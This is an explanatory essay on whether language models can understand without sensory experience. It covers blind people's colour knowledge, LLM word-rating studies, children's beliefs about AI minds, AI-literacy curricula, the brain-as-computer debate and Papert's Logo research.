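People blind from birth have never seen colour, so what they know about it is a good test of what language can teach. The philosopher John Locke thought language could teach them very little about colour. Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described the common intuition that a blind person could learn, as an arbitrary fact, that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding (National Eye Institute, 2021).

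Their results went against it. Blind adults, like sighted ones, expected two bananas to be the same colour and could explain why. Emma Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society that the two groups also made similar judgements about kinds of object they had never heard of. Nobody can have told them those answers, so they must have worked them out from a general theory of why things have the colours they do. Barratt thinks the blind adults almost certainly acquired this theory through language.

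A later study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Colour is useful in some objects, such as a book of fairy tales, and irrelevant or distracting in others, such as painkillers. The study concludes that people learn about appearance from language partly by reasoning about causes. So a blind person who knows what children's books are for can infer that a particular one is likely to be colourful without having heard it described.

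Simple statistical learning probably helps too. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many blind people associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. Language models can reproduce such associations. Blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, cites this as evidence that colour can be an abstract idea.

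Blind people's knowledge of size and colour has gaps, some of them odd. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, argued that ordinary speech is a poor source of such facts. One reason may be that people seldom mention what everyone present can see.

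Brain scans suggest that sight contributes less to understanding some "visual" words than one might expect. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared the brains of blind and sighted people as they judged the meanings of words such as "flash" and "sparkle", and found no especially large differences. Other studies have found that colour words activate visual areas in sighted people only. On one view, sighted people store knowledge of colours in both abstract and sensory forms, and blind people lack only the sensory form.

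This is strong evidence against the idea that nobody can understand a thing without having perceived it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a blind child has touch, hearing, a body and parents who talk to her about what she is holding. She can learn other words from the many she has grounded directly, which a model that learns from text alone cannot do.

### Rating words for smell and movement

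*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model can learn from text. The study used two existing collections of word ratings. One, from 829 people, covers seven general features, such as how exciting, pleasant or easy to imagine a thing is. The other, from 3,500 people, covers six senses, including sensations inside the body, and movement with five parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it. The researchers gave four models the same task for about 4,400 words. Because the models at first responded that they had no body, the researchers asked them how much human beings experience each thing.

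People don't agree perfectly with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Model | Learned from | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
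| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worse on senses and movement, even though those comparisons used far fewer pairs of people, which should have made a difference harder to detect. The match on movement was especially poor. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

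GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement, and for 26% of the variation when Gemini was compared with PaLM. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take this as a sign that images enrich what models learn from language, and ask whether sound or smell would add more.

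The evidence that images help is limited, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Gemini was also trained on images but didn't match people on any of the senses, including sight. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images probably help, but a better model can apparently learn more about the senses from text as well.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by asking them to rate nouns on 14 features. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. In the two small models the team examined more closely, ratings of sensory features were still the weakest.

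The models did much worse when they were asked what an abstract word brought to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. When the team sorted the answers into categories and compared how often each came up for each word, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. Neither larger models nor ones that can process images closed the gap. So models have a good deal of information about which words people connect with feelings, but feelings don't shape their answers in the same way unless someone asks about feelings.

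Part of this gap may come from the style of answering that models learn in post-training, since models that had only gone through pretraining were moderately closer to people. A person who writes dictionaries might also respond to "art" with synonyms, but that wouldn't show that she had never been to a concert.

### Whether understanding has to be experienced

Some philosophers think contact with the world would still not be enough, because understanding requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the fact that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. A person can learn this number and in some way understand it, but she seems to understand it much better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. These philosophers say she has gained something she can consciously picture, and that "seeing" how things fit together is more than a figure of speech.

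The Sun has about 1.3 million times the Earth's volume, so it is about 109 times as wide. If the Sun were a bowling ball, the Earth would be a peppercorn 2 millimetres across, about 23 metres away. A program that stores the measurements can work all this out and answer any number of what-if questions about it. People may need the peppercorn only because they are bad at handling numbers in the millions. If so, the picture is an aid to understanding, and a system that handles such numbers easily can do without it.

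Some people have no mental pictures. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar and a pioneer of three-dimensional computer graphics, has said that he cannot form any, and it would be strange to conclude that he doesn't understand shapes. This counts against requiring imagery, but Catmull is conscious, and someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could say that he experiences the relations between shapes in some other way. A physicist in dreamless sleep is a harder case for this view, because she surely still understands physics. The view then has to require only that she could consciously grasp it if she woke up, which makes it less clear what the experience adds to the knowledge she keeps while asleep.

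Consciousness alone would not be enough for understanding. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs but cannot read them. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean nothing to her. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might not understand its own words. He thinks it would also need beliefs that could be right or wrong for the model itself. Few philosophers who require consciousness would disagree, since they present it as one condition among others.

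If understanding requires consciousness, nothing in the last two sections could settle whether a machine understands, not even a perfect score or a perfect inner model. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis would leave open whether it understands any number theory until someone found out whether it is conscious, and there is no accepted test for that. Machines could still understand in principle, unless only living things can be conscious. But people would need another word for whatever enables an unconscious system to find a proof and explain it, and they would use that word in most of the places where they now say "understanding".

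Chen and colleagues mention a more modest view, that experience provides a separate kind of understanding, which beings without consciousness may lack. On this view, the blind adults in Bedny's study understand why two bananas match but lack one kind of understanding of yellow. A language model that isn't conscious would lack that kind of understanding of yellow too, and also of pain, hunger and grief, which blind people know from experience.

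## What children think about machine minds, and what lessons change

Children have opinions about what machines feel and know before anyone teaches them about AI. Psychologists study these opinions as mental state attribution, which means crediting a person or machine with thoughts, feelings, wishes or perceptions. Teresa Flanagan and colleagues (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The children thought Alexa had more humanlike thoughts and emotions than the Roomba, even though only the Roomba moves around by itself. They doubted that either device could feel a tickle but thought it would be wrong to hit or shout at them.

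Appearance also affects children's judgments about robot minds. In a study by Federico Manzi and colleagues (2020), five-year-olds were more inclined than seven- and nine-year-olds to attribute mental states to either of two robots. The older children distinguished more between the robots and attributed more mental states to the more humanlike one, although a humanlike appearance is poor evidence of a mind.

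In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent time with a robot called Robovie before an experimenter put it in a closet despite its protests. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie was intelligent and had feelings. The 15-year-olds attributed less to it than the younger children did, but more than half of them still saw it as a social being with a mind. The children also accepted that people could buy and sell it. A hidden researcher was controlling the robot, so the children who heard intelligence in its words were partly responding to a person's intelligence.

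These answers are hard to interpret because children may be playing along. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a research review, identifies eight studies in which children knew they were dealing with a machine and suspended their disbelief to play. Adults also say things like "the printer hates me" without meaning them literally.

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) measured children's brain activity while they made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, or with both. Children who strongly believed that the chatbot could see or hear had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. People use this region when they think about what others are thinking. One explanation is that a parent can make sense of the chatbot's odd replies, which leaves the child less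 to work out. But the region has other functions, so its activity is only weak evidence of what the children were thinking.

By the age of nine or ten, many children have heard of AI but don't have much idea what it is. *What Do Children Think About AI?* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher) reports a survey of 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus, carried out between late 2023 and spring 2024. Among them, 58% had heard of AI and 42% said they knew what it was. Robots came up most often in their definitions (50 pupils), while only 12 described AI as smart. When the pupils picked out examples of AI from eight pictures, 199 chose a robot, 172 a chatbot and 42 a landline phone. Only seven of the 180 invited schools took part, and chatbots have become much more common since.

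### How AI would solve a puzzle

In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (about 8 to 14 years old) each solved at least two ARC puzzles, coloured grids that researchers also use to test AI, at a University of Washington science event for schools. They then wrote whether they thought AI could solve the puzzles, and how. Their explanations fell into three groups of nearly equal size.

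| How AI would do it | Children | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is clever by nature | 34 | "because they are really smart" |
| It follows rules or knowledge that people gave it | 34 | "If the people who program it can, AI can do it too" |
| It learns from data | 38 | "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn" |

Natural cleverness became a less common explanation in each higher grade, and none of the 21 children in grades 7 and 8 gave it. By grade 7, learning from data was the most common explanation. Dangol and colleagues measured the link between grade and explanation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). They found a chi-squared value of 32.00, so V = √(32 ÷ (106 × 2)), or about 0.39, where the 2 is one less than the number of explanations.

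That test is unreliable with small groups, and the study had only two third-graders and eight eighth-graders. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 21 oldest children cited natural cleverness. If every child had the same 32% probability of giving that explanation, the probability that none of those 21 would do so is about 1 in 3,000. But older children who come to a science event may simply have picked up words like "data" and "training", and one written sentence doesn't show how well they understand them.

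Experience with AI made no detectable difference, even for children who had used chatbots. Some of them may have used a chatbot like a search engine. One sixth-grader wrote that AI could solve the puzzles because "it has the entire web at its access".

The children who wrote about data were closest to the truth but described only part of it. Dangol and colleagues point out that developers also train recent models with rewards for solving problems, which is neither programming in rules nor showing examples. A boy in grade 8 came close to describing this when he wrote that AI systems "can learn over time by trying over and over again".

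Before the main study, eight children invented puzzles they thought would be easy for them and hard for AI. A seven-year-old asked for a circle made only of squares, because he expected AI to insist on a perfectly round one. An eight-year-old wrote a riddle about someone trapped in a box with a baseball bat, who gets out by swinging and missing three times. He thought AI wouldn't get the joke. A nine-year-old asked how to start a relationship and explained that "AI doesn't know about relationships".

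The first two predictions were about what AI can do, and current chatbots can explain jokes like this one and draw a rough circle on a grid. If the girl's prediction was also about ability, a chatbot can easily pick "get to know each other" from her four options. But she may have meant that a chatbot has never had a friend, and better answers wouldn't prove that wrong.

### What curricula ask for

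AI4K12, an American project, publishes guidelines on what children should learn about AI in each group of grades. Its *Big Idea 3* (2020) covers learning, and the first strand, "Nature of Learning (Humans vs. machines)", compares how people and computers learn.

| Grades | Pupils should be able to | The comparison |
|---|---|---|
| K–2 | Describe how people and computers learn | Computers find patterns in data or learn by trial and error. People also learn by watching, asking, being told and experimenting |
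| 3–5 | Tell the two ways of learning apart | Both can use patterns or trial and error, but people can adapt to unfamiliar situations |
| 6–8 | Contrast human learning with machine learning | Computers need a lot of data or up to millions of trials, and solve narrowly defined problems |
| 9–12 | Define three kinds of machine learning and find a human parallel for each | Learning from labelled examples is like being corrected by a coach. Learning from rewards is like trying out moves in a video game |

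The strand moves from the differences between people and computers towards their similarities as pupils get older. The chart dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and AI4K12's *Big Idea 3* web page still labels it a draft. The statement for grades 6–8 that computers "only solve narrowly defined problems" was reasonable then, but it is false of today's language models. The contrast for grades 3–5 has also weakened, since GPT-6 Astra usually needs fewer moves than a typical person to win a game it has never seen. The statement for the youngest children, that computers learn differently from people, is still the most accurate. A model still needs far more words than a child, and its weights usually stop changing once people start using it.

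On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the PISA school tests, launched their own framework for AI lessons. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, it contains 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Schools don't have to follow the framework, but it will feed into the 2029 PISA tests, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time.

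Unlike the AI4K12 strand, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) makes claims about understanding as well as learning. Learners at its basic level know that AI "lacks authentic context or understanding". In the accompanying exercise, a teacher introduces phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and the class works out which are misleading and why. At the next level, pupils might make a poster or podcast to correct a myth such as "AI understands like humans".

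The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), describes the knowledge behind these exercises. It puts "learn" in quotation marks when referring to machines, and lists emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking and originality among the things AI simulates but does not have. The three levels have no set ages because children start with very different experience of AI.

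The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, takes a similar position for people of all ages. A summary of its recommendation, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), describes AI as "unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans". CSTA, the American computer science teachers' association, starts with a less contentious idea. In its *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* (2025), the youngest children learn that AI is a tool that people create.

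### An hour without computers

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Unplugged Activities on Machine Learning and Their Evaluation Through Mental States Attribution* (2026), tested whether a short lesson changes the mental states children attribute to an AI. At a book fair and a science fair in Italy, groups of children aged 9 to 12 watched a film of a robot that cleaned the ocean, sorting fish from rubbish without a mistake. They then answered 26 questions about the robot, such as whether the AI could understand, with "a lot" (2 points), "a little" (1) or "not at all" (0). After ten paper-based tasks on how machines learn, they answered the same questions again. The session took about an hour, and 104 children completed both questionnaires.

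The children's scores rose on the questions about knowledge, which cover learning, remembering, deciding and understanding. The effect was small (d = 0.29). Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they varied between children. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 61% of the children would have moved up and 39% down. Chance would seldom produce an effect this large (p = 0.004).

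Scores fell slightly on the questions about feelings, wishes, imagination and perception, but none of these falls was statistically significant, so they may well be due to chance. Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge this in their results. In their conclusion, however, they write as if the lesson had taught children to attribute these things to machines less and so to avoid humanising them, which the data don't support.

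The rise in the knowledge scores is also hard to attribute to the lesson alone, because the study had no control group. The children answered the same questions twice within about an hour, and in between an adult kept talking about how machines learn. Some may have changed their answers to match what they thought the adults wanted. A second group that watched the film and then spent an hour on something else would have helped separate these explanations.

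### One task, first as a person and then as a machine

In one of the ten tasks, children saw three families of made-up characters and decided which family a newcomer belonged to. The machine's rule was to choose the family that shared the most features with the newcomer, counting every feature equally. This rule is hard to follow because people give some features more weight than others. Many children would put a character in the family with the same shape of head, whatever its ears looked like.

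A teacher could run the task with a table instead of drawings. These characters are new, but the rule is from Baldoni's lesson.

| | Head | Ears | Eyes | Nose | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zogs | round | pointed | one | long | webbed |
| Mips | square | floppy | two | short | clawed |
| Tals | triangular | none | three | none | hooves |
| Bo, the newcomer | round | floppy | two | short | webbed |

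1. The children sort Bo as they like and explain their choice. Many will probably say that Bo is a Zog because of the round head. Some may ask who Bo's parents are, which is a sensible question about a family.
2. They sort Bo again as the machine would, with one point for each matching feature. The Zogs get 2 points (head and feet), the Mips get 3 (ears, eyes and nose) and the Tals get none. The machine's answer is Mip.
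3. The class discusses who is right. The table can't settle this, because nobody has said what makes someone a Zog. A person can go and find out, but the machine has only the features and the rule.

Older pupils can also let the machine learn. Suppose the teacher reveals that Bo is a Zog. The pupils add half a point to the value of each feature that pointed to the Zogs and subtract half a point from each one that pointed to the Mips. A match on head or feet is now worth 1.5 points, and a match on ears, eyes or nose is worth 0.5. Bo scores 3 as a Zog and 1.5 as a Mip, so the machine now classifies Bo correctly. These values act as weights do in a neural network, though real training makes much smaller corrections over far more examples. AI4K12 suggests teaching this kind of adjustment in grades 6 to 8.

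The pupils can then try Kip, who has a square head, pointed ears, one eye, a long nose and clawed feet. With equal values, Kip would be a Zog by 3 points to 2, but with the new values Kip is a Mip by 3 to 1.5. One correction about Bo has changed the machine's answer about Kip, and the class can discuss whether a single example was enough to justify that.

Baldoni and colleagues moved on to photographs of birds. Children saw some examples and had to decide whether a machine that had learned from those examples would recognise other pictures. Every picture was of a bird, but some showed only a detail, such as an eye. People can recognise a bird from its eye because they know what the rest of a bird looks like. The children had to set that knowledge aside and judge how similar each picture was to the examples. Seymour Papert had recommended deliberately imitating a machine in this way decades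 earlier.

Such lessons can also mislead. The bird lesson's conclusions hold for a simple program trained on a few photographs, but an image model trained on a vast collection may well recognise a bird from its eye. In another task, the children chose the three best pictures out of six for teaching a machine to recognise dogs, and the intended answer left out dogs surrounded by people. That makes sense with only three pictures, but developers training on millions want cluttered scenes too, and AI4K12's chart calls for many viewing angles and contexts. Teachers therefore need to say what kind of machine the class is imitating.

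### Longer lessons and younger children

The same Italian research group had earlier tested a much longer course in a better-designed study. In *Does Any AI-Based Activity Contribute to Develop AI Conception?* (2024), Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues studied twelve fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Turin, each of which had three programming lessons. Six of the classes, chosen at random within each school, then had four more lessons in which children programmed a small robot to avoid obstacles, follow a line and obey spoken commands. The analysis covered 192 children, 110 with the extra lessons and 82 without, who answered the same kind of questions about machine minds. Baldoni and colleagues concluded that the course did not give children a proper idea of AI.

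The content of the lessons may explain this. The children made the robot avoid obstacles by writing a rule that it should turn when its sensor detected something ahead. They used ready-made software to turn speech into text, but they never trained a machine on examples. Nothing in these lessons would have changed the mind of a child who already believed that AI follows rules that people write, as a third of the children in Dangol's study did. The one-hour lesson focused on examples and mistakes, which may be why it changed some answers, though the weaker design of that study makes the two results hard to compare.

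Randi Williams, Hae Won Park and Cynthia Breazeal (2019) taught much younger children, about four to six years old, using a robot the children could train. The median score on a test of what they were taught was 70%, so children that age can learn some basic concepts. Those who did better tended to see robots as people who were smarter than themselves, while those who did worse tended to see them as toys that were not as smart. This is only a correlation, and children who already found robots impressive may have paid more attention.

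Still, it points the same way as the rise in knowledge scores in Baldoni's one-hour lesson. Baldoni and colleagues had expected that rise because earlier research found that adults who knew more about how an algorithm worked credited it with more of a mind. So teaching children how AI works may not make them think less of its mental abilities. Judging a curriculum by how firmly children deny those abilities could make a good lesson look like a failure.

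### Whether to tell children that machines don't understand

In Baldoni's questionnaire, a rise in the number of children who said that AI can understand counted as a sign of progress. Under the OECD and European Union framework, the same answer looks like a misconception. The two can't both be right unless "understand" means something different in each.

The main argument for telling children that AI doesn't understand is that it protects them. The OECD and European Union cite a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, and some had chosen to talk to one instead of a person about something serious. A child who thinks a chatbot understands her may expect it to care about her and to know what is good for her. The way adults describe AI probably affects such beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects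 What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who saw language models presented as companions credited them with more mental capacities than other participants did.

Children who are taught as fact that AI does not understand are learning one side of an open dispute. The claim is true if understanding requires conscious experience and the systems have none. On an ability-based account, it is false for many subjects, and on a model-based account, it depends on what a particular network contains. Language researchers split almost evenly on a similar question in the 2022 survey. Adding "like humans" makes the claim much easier to defend, since people and models clearly differ in how they learn and where they fail. The Council of Europe's summary includes those words in one place but elsewhere says flatly that AI "lacks real understanding".

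Such statements also go out of date quickly. The children in Dangol's first group agreed that AI couldn't use Google, though some chatbots could already search the web. Dangol and colleagues warn that existing lessons encourage misconceptions about what the newest models can't do, and suggest teaching a core of lasting ideas and adding short modules as the technology changes. The 2026 framework is already open to this objection. Its claim that AI lacks originality is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, unless originality means something other than producing what nobody had produced before.

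A child whose teacher says that AI doesn't understand anything may think this limits what AI can do. When it then solves her homework and explains every step, she may decide that the teacher was wrong about AI in general, including its risks. Worse, she could believe the teacher and conclude that something without understanding can't mislead or manipulate anyone.

The warnings meant to protect children hold whether or not language models understand English. A chatbot can sound certain and be wrong. A company decides how it behaves and may profit when people keep talking to it. The chatbot learned to write from text in which people describe their feelings, so its saying "I missed you" is poor evidence that it missed anyone.

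The framework's exercise on misleading phrases is better than the knowledge statement behind it, because it asks children to give reasons. A teacher could ask what the AI is supposed to understand, and how the class could check. Nine-year-olds can answer this for the sorting machine. It gives the right family for characters that fit its rule, but it can't find out who Bo's parents are. To test whether a chatbot understands a poem, they could change a line and see whether the chatbot's explanation changes sensibly. They would still have to decide whether passing that test is enough to count as understanding, and they may well disagree.

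If a four-year-old worries that Alexa is lonely at night, a parent can tell her that Alexa is a machine that plays back words, isn't alive and doesn't need company. Almost everyone in the dispute over whether machines understand would accept that as a fair thing to tell her.

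## The computer as a model of the mind, in science and in the classroom

Adults who tell a child that Alexa is only a machine often describe themselves in machine terms, saying they can't "process" the news or don't have the "bandwidth" for a problem. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, list phrases like these alongside ones that describe machines as if they were people, such as a laptop that is "sleeping" or a camera that "sees" a face. The word "computer" first meant a person who did calculations.

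In 1936 Alan Turing wanted an exact definition of calculating by rule, so he imagined a clerk with squared paper who looks at one symbol at a time, writes or erases something, and moves on according to a fixed list of instructions. He replaced the clerk with an imaginary machine, then proved that one such machine could do the work of all the others if their instructions were written on its paper. This is the idea behind the programmable computer.

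In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts applied logic to the brain by treating a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or doesn't. If a cell fires only when cells A and B both signal to it, it computes "A and B". If a signal from either one is enough, it computes "A or B". A cell that fires unless cell A stops it computes "not A". Enough of these cells, connected in the right way, can compute any logical function.

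In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began to write programs as theories of thinking. Their Logic Theorist, written with Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference and searched for a step that would reduce it. Newell and Simon also asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the program's steps. They were comparing procedures, Marr's middle level, as well as results. In 1976 they proposed that a physical system that handles symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence.

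Computers also changed what psychologists felt able to study. Behaviourists had insisted that one could study only the behaviour of remembering. In *The Second Self*, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle (1984) argues that engineers helped make memory a respectable subject in psychology again by talking freely about a machine's memory.

### Like a computer, computing, or a program

People who say that the brain is a computer may mean any of three things:

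- The brain is like a computer. This is a comparison, which can be apt in some respects and misleading in others.
- The brain computes. This is a literal claim about what the brain does. An abacus helps people compute without being much like a laptop, so the brain could compute without resembling one either.
- The mind is a program. If so, the same mind could in principle run on nerve cells, on silicon or in Searle's room full of paper.

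Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. The many differences between nerve cells and transistors weaken the comparison between brains and computers, but someone who thinks the mind is a program already believes that it doesn't matter what the program runs on. Searle's argument was about programs, so one can accept it and still think that the brain computes.

Much of the remaining dispute arises because people use the word "computer" in two ways. For most people, a computer is a manufactured device that follows instructions in sequence and keeps its memory apart from its processor. In a brain, by contrast, billions of nerve cells work at once, the connections that store what a person has learned also do the processing, and the whole system steers a body whose movements change what it senses next.

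Computer scientists use the word "computer" more broadly, for any physical system that could compute whatever is computable, given enough time and storage. They mean it literally when they talk about quantum computers and DNA computers. A person with enough paper fits this definition, because she could carry out any program by hand. A thrown ball doesn't fit, because its path solves one kind of equation but can't be used to sort a list of names.

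Some neuroscientists conclude that there is nothing left to argue about, because the brain is a computer in one sense and not in the other. That settles how to use the word, but it leaves open questions about the brain. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends a more specific claim, that the brain is probably an analog computer. An analog computer represents a quantity by another quantity that rises and falls with it, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. This claim is more useful than a definition because experiments could show that it is wrong.

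The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* from his 2026 book, argues that the brain is not literally a computer because nobody can program it. A programmer sets the parts of a system as she likes to reach a goal. Evolution doesn't program the brain this way, since the genome contains no list of synaptic strengths and natural selection has no goal. The brain doesn't program itself either. Synapses change according to their own laws, and a cat can't program itself to play chess. Brette points out that McCulloch and Pitts's network computes a given function only if somebody outside it chooses the connections. The same is true of a heap of loose transistors, which nobody would call a computer.

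Brette's argument is convincing about synapses, but it looks wrong when he extends it to whole people. A clerk in a calculating office was programmable in very nearly his sense, since her supervisor could hand her a list of instructions and she would follow it. The argument also has an odd result for language models. Brette says a brain has no line between fixed settings and changing activity, because its connections are always changing too. A released language model does have that line, because its weights stay fixed while its activations change. But nobody chose those weights one by one. Training changed them by a fixed procedure, so they are not a program in Brette's sense either.

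Brette recognises that whether the brain computes is a further question. He thinks the study of the brain needs more biology and fewer theories modelled on computers. Marr allowed that the brain is a computer in a sense, but warned that "to say this without qualification is misleading" and preferred to call it an information-processing device.

Baria and Cross accept that the broad definition may make the claim literally true, but they worry about how the public will understand it. They note that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, and that an institution advertising this should reconsider if people started using rifles to punch holes in their documents.

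### Papert's turtle

Seymour Papert hoped that children could use the computer as a model of thinking without coming to think like computers. He had worked in Geneva with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who believed that children build their own knowledge, before he and his colleagues at MIT developed Logo, a programming language for children. In *Mindstorms*, Papert (1980) explains the idea through the Turtle, a small robot or a shape on a screen that draws a line as it moves. The command FORWARD 50 moves it 50 steps, and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees. Repeating both commands four times draws a square.

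Suppose a girl wants to draw a triangle with equal sides. She knows that each corner measures 60 degrees, so she repeats FORWARD 50 and RIGHT 60 three times, and the Turtle draws half a hexagon. To find out why, she can walk the triangle herself. At each corner she has to turn 120 degrees, because the turn is measured from the direction she was walking in. She changes the 60 to 120, and the Turtle draws the triangle.

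Programmers call such a mistake a bug, and they call the process of finding and fixing it debugging. Papert thought many children give up on a subject because they believe they have either "got it" or "got it wrong". A program almost never works the first time, so a child who programs learns to ask whether the program can be fixed. He hoped she would then ask the same about her spelling or long division.

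Papert also thought that children lacked words for systematic procedures, and that this might be why most of them can't list all the pairs of coloured beads until the fifth or sixth grade. For a programmer, the task is a short procedure that pairs the first colour with each of the others, then does the same with the second colour, and so on. This procedure has a bug, because it lists each pair twice, for example as red–blue and blue–red. With four colours it gives 12 pairs, when there are only 6.

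Critics feared that children who worked with computers would begin to think mechanically. Papert replied that a child who deliberately imitates a machine, taking each step literally, learns to say what mechanical thinking is and what it isn't. She can then use mechanical thinking for long division and set it aside when a friend is upset. He thought contact with computers could be the "best conceivable antidote" to mechanical thinking. The Italian children who sorted made-up characters by a machine's rule were doing this kind of exercise.

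### Thirty hours of Logo

In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, Pea and Kurland (1984) tested whether learning Logo improves planning, a skill that programmers need and that is useful elsewhere. Children in two classes at a private school in Manhattan programmed for about 30 hours over the year, mostly on projects they chose themselves. The researchers then showed 32 children, half of them from these classes, a map of a classroom and asked for the shortest route on which one person could do six chores. Washing a table and pushing in its chairs on the same visit gives a shorter route than finishing each chore before starting the next.

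The shortest possible route scored 100, and a route 30% longer scored 70. The table gives average scores for the children's last plans. A few averages reached or passed 100 because the researchers had to estimate the distance for chores that a child forgot.

| Children | Early in the year | Four months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 8–9, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| Aged 8–9, no Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
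| Aged 11–12, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | 11.1 |
| Aged 11–12, no Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 | 19.5 |

The Logo children scored higher both times, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they gained less than the others. Pea and Kurland chose children who had already spent a lot of time on Logo, which may explain their early lead. With eight children in each row, the study could have detected only a large effect.

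The next year Pea and Kurland made the task more like programming. Children now gave commands to a simulated robot and could ask to see their plan so far or a list of the remaining chores. On the third attempt, the Logo children's plans took the robot about 1,162 seconds on average, and the other children's took about 1,135. The best possible plan took about 900, and 16 adults who had never programmed averaged 979. The Logo children were also no more likely than the others to check their plans or to improve an old plan instead of trying a different one, habits that debugging should have taught them.

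Pea and Kurland thought the teaching was the most likely explanation. They read Papert as telling teachers not to teach, but not what to do instead. They saw no inherent limit in Logo.

Papert (1984), in *New Theories for New Learnings*, answered that looking for "the effect" of programming was meaningless. He imagined a world that has just invented the pencil, where researchers put one pencil in a classroom and wait to see whether great things happen. He also said people had misread his phrase "learning without teaching". He meant that children could pick up programming from the people around them, as babies pick up speech, not that they should sit alone with a computer. Papert (1987), in *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, added that planning was a poor choice of test. Many children worked in Logo by feel and found it a relief from the planning that school demanded.

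Papert described his earlier claim accurately, because *Mindstorms* says plainly that computers won't inevitably have the effects he hoped for. The weakness in his defence is that if a failed test shows only that the classroom had the wrong culture, no test could count against Logo. He was also willing to cite a controlled experiment by Douglas Clements and Dominic Gullo, in which children who learned Logo improved more on some thinking skills than children who used teaching software.

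A later experiment supports Pea and Kurland's guess about teaching. In *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment*, 48 third-graders were randomly assigned to either 26 weeks of explicit, thorough Logo lessons or a control group. The Logo group scored higher on a test of how they managed their own thinking, though planning may have benefited less than other skills.

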